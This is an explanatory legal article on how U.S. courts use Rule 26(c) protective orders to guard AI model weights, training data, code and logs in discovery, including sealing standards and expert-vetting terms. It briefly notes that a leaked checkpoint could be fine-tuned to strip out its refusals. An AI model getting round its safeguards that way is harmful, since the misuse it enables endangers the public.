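# Protective Orders for Confidential Model Weights and Training Data in AI Litigation: What Rule 26(c) Offers and Where It Fails Against a Leaked Checkpoint

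## What litigants ask to see, and how a protective order works

A protective order is a court order that limits who may see the evidence in a lawsuit and what they may do with it. U.S. federal judges issue these orders under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The orders exist because during discovery, before trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant evidence or make it available for inspection, and that evidence may include files that nobody outside a company has ever seen.

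Lawsuits against AI developers strain this arrangement. An author who suspects that a company trained its model on pirated copies of her books can seldom prove it without the company's own files. Those files may be the most valuable things the company owns, and anyone who receives a copy can make another. Courts order disclosure anyway. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports in *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) that on September 29, 2026, a federal court approved terms for the image generator Midjourney to disclose its training data to the film studios suing it, including Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Under the terms, which the two sides negotiated themselves, Midjourney must copy all the image and video data used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control.

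### How discovery works

Under Rule 34, one party can send the other a written request to produce documents or electronic files, or to let its representatives inspect, copy, test or sample them. No judge has to approve the request first. The recipient ordinarily has 30 days to answer in writing, and must either agree to each item or object with specific reasons. Because the rule covers inspection as well as copying, a company can sometimes satisfy a request without letting the files leave its control.

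Litigants can request only material that bears on a claim or defense, and the burden of producing it must be proportionate to its likely value. Privileged material, such as advice from a company's own lawyers, is excluded. An article by the law firm Sterne Kessler on discovery of AI training data gives an example of the proportionality limit from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the books used to train Meta's Llama models. The judge confined one part of discovery to the refined datasets because the raw data was "massive compared to the datasets actually used". A company cannot refuse a request only because the material is secret. If the material is relevant, the company usually produces it under a protective order. The next section explains the legal test for these orders.

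When the two sides disagree, their lawyers must first try to settle the matter themselves. If they fail, the requesting party can ask the court to compel an answer. A company that disobeys the resulting order risks penalties ranging from paying the other side's legal fees to losing the case by default. The district judge presiding over the case often refers these disputes to a magistrate judge, whom the court's district judges appoint for a fixed term. The losing side can ask the district judge to overturn a magistrate judge's discovery ruling, but district judges review these rulings with deference. In practice, a magistrate judge often decides how much a developer must disclose.

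Defendants also seek discovery from plaintiffs. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reported that a magistrate judge in the Midjourney litigation ordered the studios to produce some data on their own use of AI, but rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or as seeking the lawyers' protected work product.

### Four kinds of material

Litigants in AI cases mostly ask to see source code, training data, output logs and model weights. Developers usually claim the code, data and weights as trade secrets, and sometimes the logs too. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Companies fight hard over the terms of disclosure because an owner that hands over secret files carelessly may lose its legal protection as well as the secrecy.

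Apple filed a trade secret suit against OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees had used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop hardware. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), a district judge in October ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to answer a limited set of requests on a fast schedule and allowed several depositions. The judge granted only part of Apple's request and did not decide whether its allegations are true. He did call Apple's worries about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

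**Source code** is the human-readable text of a company's programs. For an AI developer, that includes the programs that collect and filter data, train the model and serve it to users. In a copyright case, the code can show how many copies of a work the company made in the process and whether it stripped out copyright notices. In a trade secret case, an expert compares the two companies' code line by line, looking for shared passages or shared mistakes. In a case about harm to a user, the code can establish which safety filters were running at the time. The owner fears that a rival will learn its methods, most plausibly through an expert who reads the code for one client and later advises another. Courts have long addressed this concern by letting experts read code only under supervision. In the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI, the court allowed discovery into ChatGPT's source code only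 in a secure room with no internet connection, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

These restrictions make the work harder for the side reviewing the material. *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* (Zeidman, 2026) complains that parties with weak arguments now exploit technologically outdated protective orders to gain an unfair advantage. Zeidman is an expert witness with a professional interest in easier access, but the complaint is plausible. A secure room that suits a human reading a few thousand lines of code may be useless to someone who needs modern software to compare millions.

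**Training data** is the text, images or other material a model learned from. It is the most contested item in the copyright cases because it can settle whether the company copied the plaintiff's work. Sterne Kessler points to *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which the owner of the legal database Westlaw sued a legal research startup. Access to the startup's training data let the judge see the copied material and rule in February 2025 that the startup had infringed. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, has since ruled against the startup as well, but stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

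What a plaintiff can prove can depend on how much of a dataset the plaintiff gets to see. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors asked for all of English Colang, a dataset OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more. According to Debevoise, the plaintiffs argued that this subset would not reveal every infringement. OpenAI replied that its offer was a reasonable compromise and that producing everything would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. In January 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset, but gave it much of what it wanted on security by telling the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal.

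Much of the text in a training dataset may be freely available on the web, so the secret often lies less in the documents than in which sources the company used, what it threw away and how it organized the rest. Sterne Kessler, whose advice is mainly for defendants, puts the cost of collecting and curating such data at up to tens of millions of dollars. Some datasets are also embarrassing to disclose. In September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered Anthropic to give a group of music publishers the text and metadata of two datasets of pirated books, LibGen and PiLiMi (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata*, 2026). The order also covered unredacted briefs from *Bartz*, a separate suit by authors, so evidence from one case can become a target in the next.

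**Output logs** are stored records of users' prompts and the model's replies, and are evidence of how the model behaves in use rather than how the company made it. A publisher can search them for replies that reproduce its articles, or for users who read a summary instead of paying for the original. The developer can use the same logs to argue that such replies are rare. In a trade secret case, they might show that a competitor queried the model in bulk to train its own. Where a family alleges that a chatbot drew someone into harm, the log of that person's conversations may be the central exhibit. Disclosure most exposes the users, who typed in medical worries, work documents and confessions without expecting a stranger's lawyer to read them. Removing names does not always solve this problem, which a later section discusses.

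**Model weights** are the numbers learned in training that, together with the code to run them, make up a working AI model. Developers save them at intervals during training, and each saved file or set of files is a checkpoint. With a checkpoint, an expert for a copyright plaintiff could test how much of a book the model can recite with its output filters off. In a trade secret case, an expert could compare two models' weights directly. If a rival had taken a checkpoint and trained it a little further, its weights would probably still be much closer to the original's than those of a model trained from scratch. A plaintiff in a safety case would want the exact version that the injured person used, which the company may since have replaced. For many of these purposes, it would be enough to send prompts to the right version with the filters off. The owner fears that someone with access to the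 weights will steal the product itself.

### The life of a protective order

Most protective orders begin as an agreement. The lawyers on both sides draft terms, often from a template, and ask the judge to sign. The federal court for the Northern District of California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, publishes two templates, the *Model Stipulated Protective Order* (2022) for standard litigation and the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents* for cases about patents, trade secrets or other very sensitive material. The judge's signature turns the private agreement into a court order, so the court can hold a person who breaks it in contempt and punish them or coerce them to comply.

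Next, the producing party, the side that discloses the material, labels it. Under the template for sensitive cases, it marks each protected page "Confidential" or, for extremely sensitive material, "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only". An optional third label covers source code. The producing party must label only material that qualifies, and it risks sanctions if it labels everything indiscriminately. The receiving party can challenge any label, and the lawyers must then discuss the challenge by voice, not just in writing, within 14 days. If they still disagree, the producing party must ask the judge to uphold the label no later than 21 days after the challenge, and it bears the burden of persuasion. If it misses the deadline, the label no longer applies.

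The confidentiality label determines who may see the material. Outside lawyers and approved experts can see much more than the opposing company's employees. Everyone with access may use the material only for that lawsuit, and most must first agree in writing to obey the order. Under the source code option, the receiving party reads the code on a secured computer with no network connection, in a secured room, and may ask for printouts of limited portions. The order also covers excerpts, summaries and testimony that would reveal the protected information.

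A protective order can also shield people outside the lawsuit. If a party must produce a document that it has promised someone else to keep confidential, the template requires it to notify that person, who then has 14 days to object. In *Kadrey*, for example, Fox, which licenses multimedia content to Meta for AI training, asked the magistrate judge in October 2026 to protect its license agreement and to make the authors and publishers destroy unredacted copies that Meta had produced by mistake, according to PayAuthors' *Fox asks the court to shield its AI training license with Meta* (2026).

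After the final judgment and any appeals, the receiving party must return or destroy the protected material. Its duty of confidentiality continues until the owner agrees in writing to end it or a court orders otherwise.

### Why a checkpoint is unlike a memo

Lawyers designed protective orders for documents like Fox's license. If an unredacted copy reached a competitor, the competitor would learn what Meta pays and on what terms, and might negotiate harder next time. That is real harm, but it depends on the competitor understanding the document and finding a way to profit from it, and the information loses value as contracts expire.

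Unlike a memo, which informs its reader, a copied checkpoint works as the product itself for anyone with the computers and software to run it, even if they do not understand how the model works or why its makers built it as they did. The developer can no longer suspend an account, watch for misuse or withdraw a faulty version, as it can on its own servers, and the new holder can train the model further to remove its refusals.

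The ordinary steps of a protective order fit model weights badly. A lawyer can black out the sensitive paragraph of a license and produce the rest, but a file of numbers has no sensitive paragraph to black out. Labeling is awkward too. For anything that is not a document, the Northern District's template has the producing party put the legend on the outside of the container, so the label for a frontier model would go on the drive that holds it.

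A checkpoint is easier to guard in one respect, though, because nobody can memorize it. An expert who has read a memo or a clever stretch of source code leaves the room remembering it, and no judge can order her to forget. To take a checkpoint, somebody has to move the file, and a guard, a log or a computer with no network connection can stop that.

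## The good cause test and the limits of secrecy in court

A party must justify any order that restricts access to a checkpoint or keeps the plaintiff from seeing it at all. In *Public Citizen v. Liggett* (1988), the First Circuit reasoned that a party that receives documents in discovery may ordinarily publish them unless the court finds good cause to prevent it. Good cause requires showing that disclosure would cause specific harm. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret therefore needs evidence of that harm, and it needs stronger evidence once the material bears on the judge's decision on the merits.

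### What Rule 26(c) allows

Under Rule 26(c)(1) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024), a party, or an outsider who receives a discovery demand, can ask the court for a protective order. The applicant must certify that they first tried in good faith to settle the dispute with the others affected. The court may then, "for good cause", protect that party or person from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense".

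The rule lists eight kinds of order, lettered (A) to (H), and a judge may combine them. The judge can forbid the discovery (A); set its terms, including the time, the place and who pays (B); or replace the requesting party's chosen method with another (C). The judge can also put subjects off limits (D), decide who may be present (E), seal a deposition (F), or have both sides file documents at the same time in sealed envelopes (H).

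Clause (G) allows a court to order that "a trade secret or other confidential research, development, or commercial information" either "not be revealed" or "be revealed only in a specified way". AI developers rely on it most, but clause (C) may matter as much for model weights, because it lets a judge order an alternative when a party demands a copy.

A company that objects to a request must do so in time. If it ignores an inspection request, it cannot later defend itself by arguing that the request was improper, unless it already had a motion for a protective order pending. A judge who denies that motion can order the company to provide the discovery. The losing side usually pays the legal costs of the dispute, unless its position was substantially justified.

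### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26(c) mostly concerns the conditions of disclosure. A developer can also argue that the plaintiff has no right to the material because the request exceeds the relevance and proportionality limits in Rule 26(b)(1). To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the relevant information, their resources, how much the discovery would help resolve the issues, and whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit.

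In AI cases, the access-to-information factor usually favors the plaintiff, since the developer holds nearly all the evidence about how it built its model. The rulemakers anticipated this kind of imbalance when they last rewrote the proportionality test, in 2015. In their explanatory note, which the electronic discovery organization EDRM reprints in *Rule 26*, they accept that the side with more information bears more of the work of responding, "and properly so". They add that a party complaining of burden ordinarily knows most about that burden and should describe it, while a party that calls the material important should be able to explain how it bears on the issues. A boilerplate objection that a request is disproportionate is not enough.

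The list of factors does not mention the risk of theft. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, proposed adding the risk of unauthorized access to the proportionality test. It also proposed a new clause (I) in Rule 26(c)(1) that would have expressly authorized orders requiring "reasonable steps" against such access. The federal judge who chairs the responsible committee reports that it dropped the idea in October 2025 (Vance, 2025, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*). Members expected new disputes and delays if a company could withhold evidence until it approved of its opponent's cybersecurity, and thought that judges might be "ill-equipped to pass judgment on cybersecurity measures".

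The decision probably takes away little of developers' formal power, because a judge can already set security terms under clauses (B) and (G) and can treat the danger of a leak as a burden. The committee's doubt about judges' competence is more troubling for model weights, because the parties may disagree mainly about whether a particular room or server is safe enough.

### How a judge weighs a trade secret

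A developer cannot block discovery of its weights just by proving that they are a trade secret. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), a Freedom of Information Act case over the Federal Reserve's current monetary policy instructions, the Supreme Court drew on civil discovery law to decide how far the government could protect commercially sensitive information. Justice Blackmun wrote for the Court that courts recognize a qualified privilege for such information but no absolute privilege for trade secrets. He added in a footnote that orders forbidding any disclosure of them are rare, and that judges more often limit who may see them.

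The protection can also lapse with time. According to Feldman's *The Government's Commercial Data Privilege Under Exemption Five*, the Court expected the government's privilege to expire once the reason for it disappeared. By analogy, a developer's claim to secrecy is easiest to support before a model's release. Release does not end the claim if the developer sells access to the model but keeps the weights private, though a leak may do less harm as newer models replace the old one.

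For trade secrets, many courts follow the sequence that the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out in *Centurion Industries v. Warren Steurer* (1981). The party resisting discovery must first show that the information is a trade secret and that disclosure might be harmful. If it does, the requesting party must show that the secret is relevant and necessary to its case. If the requesting party fails to show need, the judge should refuse the discovery. Otherwise, the judge weighs the need against the harm and must choose safeguards for any disclosure.

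On harm, lawyers most often cite *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1986), in which several cigarette manufacturers tried to stop the plaintiffs from spreading the companies' internal documents. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the harm must be significant and that broad allegations of it, without specific examples or reasoning, do not meet Rule 26(c). *Confidential Discovery* (2012), a pocket guide for judges from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, gives much the same definition, which requires proof of "a clearly defined and serious injury".

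The Third Circuit was also skeptical of businesses that seek protective orders to avoid embarrassment. A company has to show that the embarrassment would significantly damage its competitive or financial position. A developer that wants to hide a list of pirated training sources would have a stronger argument if it explained what a competitor could learn from the way it selected and combined them.

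Need is a stricter standard than relevance. A file is relevant if it might help establish a disputed fact, but the plaintiff does not need it if material that is easier to protect can establish the same fact. Much of the dispute over secret files is therefore about substitutes. A developer that offers a substitute answering the same question weakens the plaintiff's claim to need the original. The plaintiff can reply that the substitute leaves something out, as the plaintiffs in *Tremblay* did when OpenAI offered them only the longer documents in a dataset.

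### Free speech

Rule 26(c) allows courts, on a fairly modest showing, to forbid people to repeat what they have learned, which looks like a restriction on speech. The Supreme Court addressed this objection in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984). Keith Rhinehart, who led a small religious group, sued two newspapers for defamation over their stories about him. The newspapers sought the names of the group's donors and members. A Washington state judge made the group hand over much of this information but forbade the newspapers to publish it or use it outside the lawsuit. The state's rule on protective orders matched Rule 26(c).

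The Court unanimously upheld the order, reasoning that the newspapers had obtained the information only because a court had forced their opponent to provide it, and that pretrial discovery has never been open to the public in the way that a trial is. It held that a protective order does not violate the First Amendment if the judge finds good cause, the order is limited to pretrial discovery, and the recipient remains free to publish the same information if it comes from other sources.

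Judges disagree about how much of the free speech argument remains after *Seattle Times*. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, the trial judge read that case as requiring a closer look at the protective order's effect on speech, and reversed parts of the order. The Third Circuit called this a clear error because it considered good cause the whole test. On remand, the same judge had to reconsider the order under that standard (Sarokin, 1986). Other courts give the First Amendment some weight when deciding whether good cause exists. The disagreement seldom matters to a developer protecting its weights, because it is hard to argue that a plaintiff's lawyer has an interest in publishing them.

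### Finding good cause before anyone has read the files

When parties draft a protective order together, it is usually a blanket order covering whole categories of material, so in most large cases nobody argues about individual documents at the outset. The writers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York are typical. The lawyers signed their *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) on March 18, 2025, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang approved it the next day. She found good cause based on the parties' statements that discovery would involve confidential documents whose release would cause harm. She could not have checked those statements against the documents, since the parties had not yet exchanged many of them.

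Blanket protective orders are hard to reconcile with *Cipollone*'s insistence on specific examples of harm, but the same decision approved them. The Third Circuit accepted that a judge cannot read every page in a case with hundreds of thousands of pages. The company may therefore label its documents confidential in good faith, and has to show specific harm only if someone challenges a label. The Federal Judicial Center reminds judges that the burden of justifying each document's confidentiality never moves to the challenger.

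Judge Wang's order reflects the bargain. The parties may label as confidential only the portions of a document whose disclosure is restricted by law or would harm someone's business, financial or personal interests. If someone challenges a label, the lawyers have seven days to discuss it, half the time the Northern District of California's template allows. The order also closely follows the conditions in *Seattle Times*, because it governs the pretrial phase and excludes anything a recipient lawfully learns from another source.

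In *Petition for Rulemaking*, Gjovik (2026) argues that courts' model protective orders bypass the good cause test and reverse the burden of proof. Gjovik has litigated against Apple and wrote the petition as an advocate. The Northern District of California's templates do not support the claim about burden, since they require the producing party to persuade the judge to keep a challenged confidentiality label. The complaint is more persuasive as a description of practice. Challenging a label takes time and money, and the receiving party often has little to gain if it can already use the document in the case, so many doubtful labels probably survive.

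The parties' agreement to a protective order does not bind the judge. In an earlier attempt to amend Rule 26(c), the rulemakers proposed mentioning agreed orders in the text, a practice that the federal courts' handbook for complex cases had accepted for years. Their account of the proposal, published by U.S. Courts, stressed that a judge could still require the parties to show good cause. A judge might well do so for a file as valuable as a frontier checkpoint, if only to learn what the security terms are meant to prevent.

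### When secret material reaches the judge

Labeling a document confidential under a protective order does not keep it secret once a party files it with the court. The public has a long-standing right to see court records, so that people can check what judges decide and why. To keep a filed document out of the public record, a party needs a sealing order. Judge Wang's order warns the parties that there is no presumption in favor of sealing. If a party wants to file something that its opponent has labeled confidential, the opponent has five business days to explain to the court why the material should stay secret.

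Federal appeals courts set a high standard for sealing. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that a party needs "compelling reasons", backed by specific facts, to seal papers attached to a motion that could decide the case. An earlier protective order is not enough. In *Lugosch v. Pyramid Co. of Onondaga* (2006), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied a similar rule to papers filed with a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide a case without a trial. The public's right of access begins when a party submits the papers, even if the judge has not yet ruled on the motion. The judge can seal them only after making specific findings on the record, and must seal no more than necessary.

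Both courts are more lenient with papers about a side dispute over discovery. A developer is therefore more likely to keep a technical description of its model secret if it attaches the description to a motion resisting disclosure than if the plaintiff attaches it to a motion for summary judgment. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, is an outlier and applies something closer to good cause to at least some court records.

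Trade secrets can justify sealing, and few judges would put a working set of weights on a public docket. The developer will have more difficulty sealing what experts write about the weights, such as how the model performed in a test or which books it could reproduce. A company may consider those results confidential, but they may also be the reason one side wins.

In practice, trial judges often ignore the strict standard. Engstrom's *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure* (2026) reports a study of more than two million civil dockets, in which she and her colleagues also read over 600 sealing orders by hand. Judges granted at least 90% of motions to seal. Only about half of the orders cited any legal standard, most often good cause, the test for protective orders. About 3% contained a specific factual finding, and more than half sealed entire filings. In one case the parties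 had placed 8,000 pages under seal, but when they had to defend this on appeal, they tried to justify sealing only one page.

The figures describe what judges wrote, and a judge may have weighed a request more carefully than a two-line order suggests. But the appeals courts require written findings, so a missing explanation is itself an error. Engstrom's results also undercut an earlier decision by the rulemakers. Vance reported in December 2025 that the committee had stopped work on a rule separating the two standards, on the grounds that lawyers and judges already understood the difference. In July 2026, Engstrom asked the committee to reconsider and proposed a new Rule 5.3, under which neither the parties' agreement nor a protective order would be enough to seal a filing. Public Justice backed the proposal in August in *Support for Professor Freeman Engstrom's Suggestion for a New Federal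 Rule* (2026).

Sealing is often easy to obtain. But if a newspaper or an advocacy group intervenes, or an appeals court takes an interest, the developer will have to meet the real standard with a record that has no findings. Sealing is also an imperfect safeguard against theft. Vance noted concerns that hackers might be able to reach sealed material on the courts' systems, which is a good reason never to file a checkpoint.

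Trials are even more open. Rule 43(a) requires witnesses to testify in open court unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. In *Public Citizen v. Liggett*, the trial judge at first refused to give the *Wall Street Journal* confidential documents but pointed out that it could attend the trial. Judges can shield a trade secret in the courtroom, for instance by showing an exhibit only to the jury, but a protective order from the discovery stage may not settle whether they will. Judge Wang's order leaves the use of protected material at trial to a separate agreement or order, and it stops covering information that becomes public at trial.

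### A worked example

Suppose several novelists sue a developer for training on pirated copies of their books. They ask for the weights of the developer's unreleased model to test whether it has memorized their work. The lawyers confer but cannot agree, so the developer moves for a protective order forbidding or at least limiting the disclosure.

The developer's best evidence is a sworn statement from its head of security. That person would describe what the model cost to train, how few employees can access the file and what controls they work under, and would explain that anyone with a copy could run the model without paying for any of the research. The developer's argument is stronger because the model is unreleased and competitors have not seen even its outputs. The statement would be much less persuasive if the developer had already given the same file to a contractor on looser terms.

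The developer may also argue that a thief could use the model to hurt people who have nothing to do with the case. This may be the gravest danger, but it fits the rule awkwardly. Rule 26(c)(1) protects "a party or person" from burdens such as embarrassment and expense, and clause (G) is about commercial secrets. A judge probably has discretion to consider public safety, but the trade secret argument has firmer support in the text, so a careful lawyer would lead with it.

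The novelists have to show why they need this model. They can argue that the developer's public chatbot has filters that block long quotations, so its answers are weak evidence of what the model has stored. Their expert might give the model the opening of a passage and measure the probability it assigns to each word that follows in the book. Consistently high probabilities over a long, distinctive passage would suggest memorization even if the chatbot never prints the text. This evidence could help rebut a defense of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, if the developer claims that its model learned only general patterns.

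The weakest part of the request is that it seeks an unreleased model. If the complaint covers only products on the market, the developer will argue that the unreleased model is irrelevant. The novelists would have a better answer if they were seeking an injunction against future models, or if they had evidence that the developer trained the new model on the same pirated files.

The judge would next look at less intrusive ways of getting the same evidence. The developer could admit that the books were in its training data, which would establish that it copied them but not that the model can reproduce them. Testing the public version would cost little but might miss memorization that the filters hide. A better substitute would be to let the novelists' expert send prompts to the checkpoint on the developer's own servers, with the filters off and the word probabilities visible. The novelists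 might object that the developer would see their prompts, which reveal their strategy, and could secretly substitute a different model. A neutral expert appointed by the court could run the prompts in confidence and check that the developer was using the right checkpoint.

On these facts, a judge could reasonably deny the novelists a copy and order supervised testing instead under clauses (C) and (G). The order might limit the tests to a sample of the plaintiffs' books and require the developer to certify which checkpoint was tested. The developer would normally bear its own costs of responding, although clause (B) allows the judge to divide them. The judge could also let the novelists ask again for direct access to the file if the tests proved inadequate, but they would then need to identify an analysis that could not be done by prompting the model. A stricter judge might reject even the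 supervised tests on the ground that an unreleased model is irrelevant to the claims.

If the tests go ahead and show that the model can recite whole chapters, the novelists will attach their expert's report to a motion for summary judgment. The developer could ask the court to black out details of the model's design, and might well have compelling reasons, but it would struggle to justify hiding the recitation, because the court has to evaluate it. The weights would stay on the developer's servers throughout. If the case reached trial, the expert would describe the results in open court, and the developer would have to ask separately for any limits on that testimony.

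## Who may see the material and how they must guard it

In the novelists' case, the developer could keep its weights on its own servers because the plaintiffs got their answer from a test report. Most discovery material goes to the other side, and its safety then depends on who receives it and how they store it. Two documents show what courts usually require: the Northern District of California's model order for highly sensitive cases, and the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* in the writers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft (the authors' order), which Judge Wang approved in March 2025. Much of their wording is identical, so the lawyers probably bargained over the places where the authors' order differs from the model order.

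### Three tiers

Both documents use the three labels introduced earlier. The lowest, "Confidential", covers anything that qualifies for protection under Rule 26(c), such as an internal email about marketing plans. Material belongs in the middle tier, attorneys' eyes only (AEO), if it is extremely sensitive and disclosing it would create a substantial risk of serious harm that no milder restriction could prevent. The source code tier applies the same harm test but has stricter handling rules.

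Officers and employees of the receiving company may read a confidential document if they need it for the case and, in most instances, have signed an agreement to obey the order. Nearly all of them lose access if the document is labeled AEO. Those who can still read it are the outside lawyers, approved experts, the court, the vendors and consultants who support the lawyers, and anyone who wrote or originally received the document.

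"Outside lawyers" here means the lawyers who represent the party in that lawsuit. In the Texas Business Court's *UniMachts Global v. Ayr Energy* (2026), a state trade secret case, the plaintiffs argued that the plain language of their order let them share AEO material with attorneys at BTG Advaya. The judge ruled that their lawyers of record could not share it with those attorneys.

Companies overuse the labels. In a 2024 *Discovery Order* in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that litigants often mark every non-public document "Confidential" and anything potentially sensitive "Attorneys' Eyes Only" (AEO). He did not endorse the habit, but because the "Confidential" label covered so much ordinary material, he refused to make the plaintiffs get Meta's consent before showing a confidential document to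 a deposition witness. A developer that wants a judge to treat a checkpoint as exceptional therefore gains little by pointing to its AEO label, since the developer has probably put the same label on its pricing memos.

### Lawyers who also make business decisions

The "attorneys' eyes only" tier excludes some attorneys and sometimes admits people who are not attorneys. The usual test for a company's own lawyers comes from *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), in which a trade court had refused to show confidential business information to a steel company's in-house lawyers. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in trade and patent cases, held that a judge may not exclude lawyers just because a company employs them. The judge has to look at what each lawyer does, and should be wary of those involved in "competitive decisionmaking", meaning that they advise on matters such as pricing or product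 design in light of information about a competitor.

The Ninth Circuit applied this test to a software copyright suit in *Brown Bag v. Symantec* (1992). Brown Bag's in-house lawyer advised the company on contracts, marketing and employment. The court upheld an order that kept Symantec's trade secrets from him and let an independent consultant review them. It reasoned that even if he acted in good faith, he could hardly keep advising his employer without drawing on what he would learn about its rival.

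Under an optional provision of the model order, a party that wants to show AEO material to an in-house lawyer must send the other side the lawyer's name and city and a description of the lawyer's present and foreseeable duties. Footnotes suggest further limits, such as allowing the lawyer to read the material only at the outside lawyers' offices. The model order does not allow in-house lawyers to see source code.

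The authors' order drops the test, probably because novelists and their trade association do not build language models. Designated in-house lawyers may read AEO material if they need it for the case and sign a non-disclosure agreement. But the order adds a category that in-house lawyers cannot see without permission, which covers agreements with third parties and the negotiations behind them. Those documents probably include content licenses, which would be useful to writers hoping to license their own work.

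Newspapers compete with AI companies more directly and also report on them. Judge Wang signed the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) in the news publishers' cases a day before the authors' order. It lets each receiving party name up to five in-house lawyers for AEO access, provided they have no role in which they could use the material for "Competitive or Editorial Decision-Making". That term includes pricing, licensing, product design, writing and editing, but excludes legal advice about litigation.

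The same order makes exceptions for some of the newspapers' most senior decision-makers. A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, and Meredith Levien, its chief executive, may read Microsoft's AEO material, except documents about licensing or data access deals. The exception does not cover OpenAI's material. The parties evidently treated the rule as negotiable, and Microsoft was willing to relax it for named people once its license terms were protected.

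The competitive decision-making test addresses the wrong danger for model weights, because nobody can memorize a checkpoint. Who administers the computer that holds the file matters more.

### Vetting the experts

Outside lawyers rarely understand how a model works, so access for experts largely determines whether a plaintiff can use technical evidence. Under the model order, a party that wants to show AEO material or source code to an expert must first send the other side the expert's name, résumé and current employer. It must also list everyone who has paid the expert for work in the field, and every case in which the expert has testified, in the past five years. The other side then has 14 days to object. If it does, the lawyers have seven days to settle the matter. If they can't, the party that wants to use the expert must ask the judge for permission, but the objecting party has to prove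 that the risk of harm outweighs the need for that expert.

The authors' order relies on the receiving party to police itself. Its lawyers investigate their own expert and sign a declaration that the expert:

- does not work for a direct competitor of the producing party;
- has never worked for the producing party or a direct competitor, and does not expect to;
- does not consult for a direct competitor, has not done so before, and does not expect to.

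The declaration need not name the expert. That matters because lawyers often hire consultants who will never testify, and an opponent who learns their names can guess at the legal strategy.

The difficulty is the definition of "direct competitor". The authors' order applies the term to any company that develops AI "models, tools, or services" to sell or offer to the public, whatever its size and whether or not it competes with OpenAI in any ordinary sense. A hospital software firm with an AI scheduling feature would count as a direct competitor. A professor who advised that firm for one summer ten years ago would be disqualified, because the ban on past consulting has no time limit. So would anyone who had ever worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, where many of the people who know how to examine a large model learned to do it.

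An expert who fails the test may still be allowed to see the material. The receiving party can disclose the expert's identity and explain in writing why it cannot sign the declaration. If the producing party does not file a motion to prevent the disclosure within ten days, the expert may see the material. The broad definition therefore delays plaintiffs and makes them name their expert more often than it deprives them of the expert. It probably also reduces the number of available experts, though less visibly. An academic who expects to consult for AI companies has reason to turn down the work, and plaintiffs' lawyers may prefer a less qualified expert whom they do not have to name.

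The model order is harsher in its definition of "expert", which excludes anyone who has ever worked for a party or a party's competitor. It offers no notice procedure for such people, so a plaintiff would need the other side's written consent or a court order. It also does not define "competitor", which leaves room to argue that a scheduling company is not one. A much more lenient alternative in a footnote lets an expert remain anonymous unless they are a current or expected officer, director or employee of a competitor. Another footnote suggests barring the expert from some kinds of work until the case ends.

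Both procedures screen experts for divided loyalties, but neither tests whether an expert can keep a file safe or requires any information about the expert's computers. An honest professor with a poorly maintained laboratory server may be a greater risk to a checkpoint than a former Google engineer.

### The source code rules

The third tier restricts how people may read the material as well as who they are. The two documents differ on several points.

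| | Model order | Authors' order |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Secured, in a secured room, with no internet or network access | Standalone, with hardware comparable to what the producing party's own programmers use |
| Notice of a visit | No fixed period | Five business days, with the names of those attending |
| Devices | No copying onto any recordable medium | No outside phones, computers, cameras or flash drives in the room |
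| Monitoring | By sight, only to prevent copying | The same, but from outside the room |
| Outside experts | No fixed number | Three |
| Printing | Limited portions, for court papers, depositions or trial | A reasonable amount for the same purposes, with no more than 50 consecutive pages |
| Scans of printed code | Forbidden | Allowed, with the source code label |
| Transport | No specific rule | By hand or reliable courier, never over a network |

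Under the order, the reviewer first leaves all devices in a secure place outside the room. The reviewer then searches the code on the standalone machine and may type notes, which can include the names of functions and variables but no lines of code. At the end of the day, the reviewer copies the notes to a storage device while the producing party supervises. To get a printout, the reviewer saves the chosen files in a folder on the machine, and the producing party has five business days to deliver three paper copies or object to the amount. The reviewer must keep the printed pages in a locked area. The 50-page limit applies to each consecutive stretch of code, which prevents anyone from printing a whole program in order.

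Rules like these prompted the complaint by Zeidman, the expert witness, about outdated protective orders. *Source Code Protective Orders*, published by DisputeSoft, a firm that also supplies experts, traces the restrictions to patent litigation, where a competitor who studied the code could learn how to design around a patent. That history explains the strictness but does not justify it in every copyright case, because an author whose expert reads OpenAI's code is not trying to design around anything.

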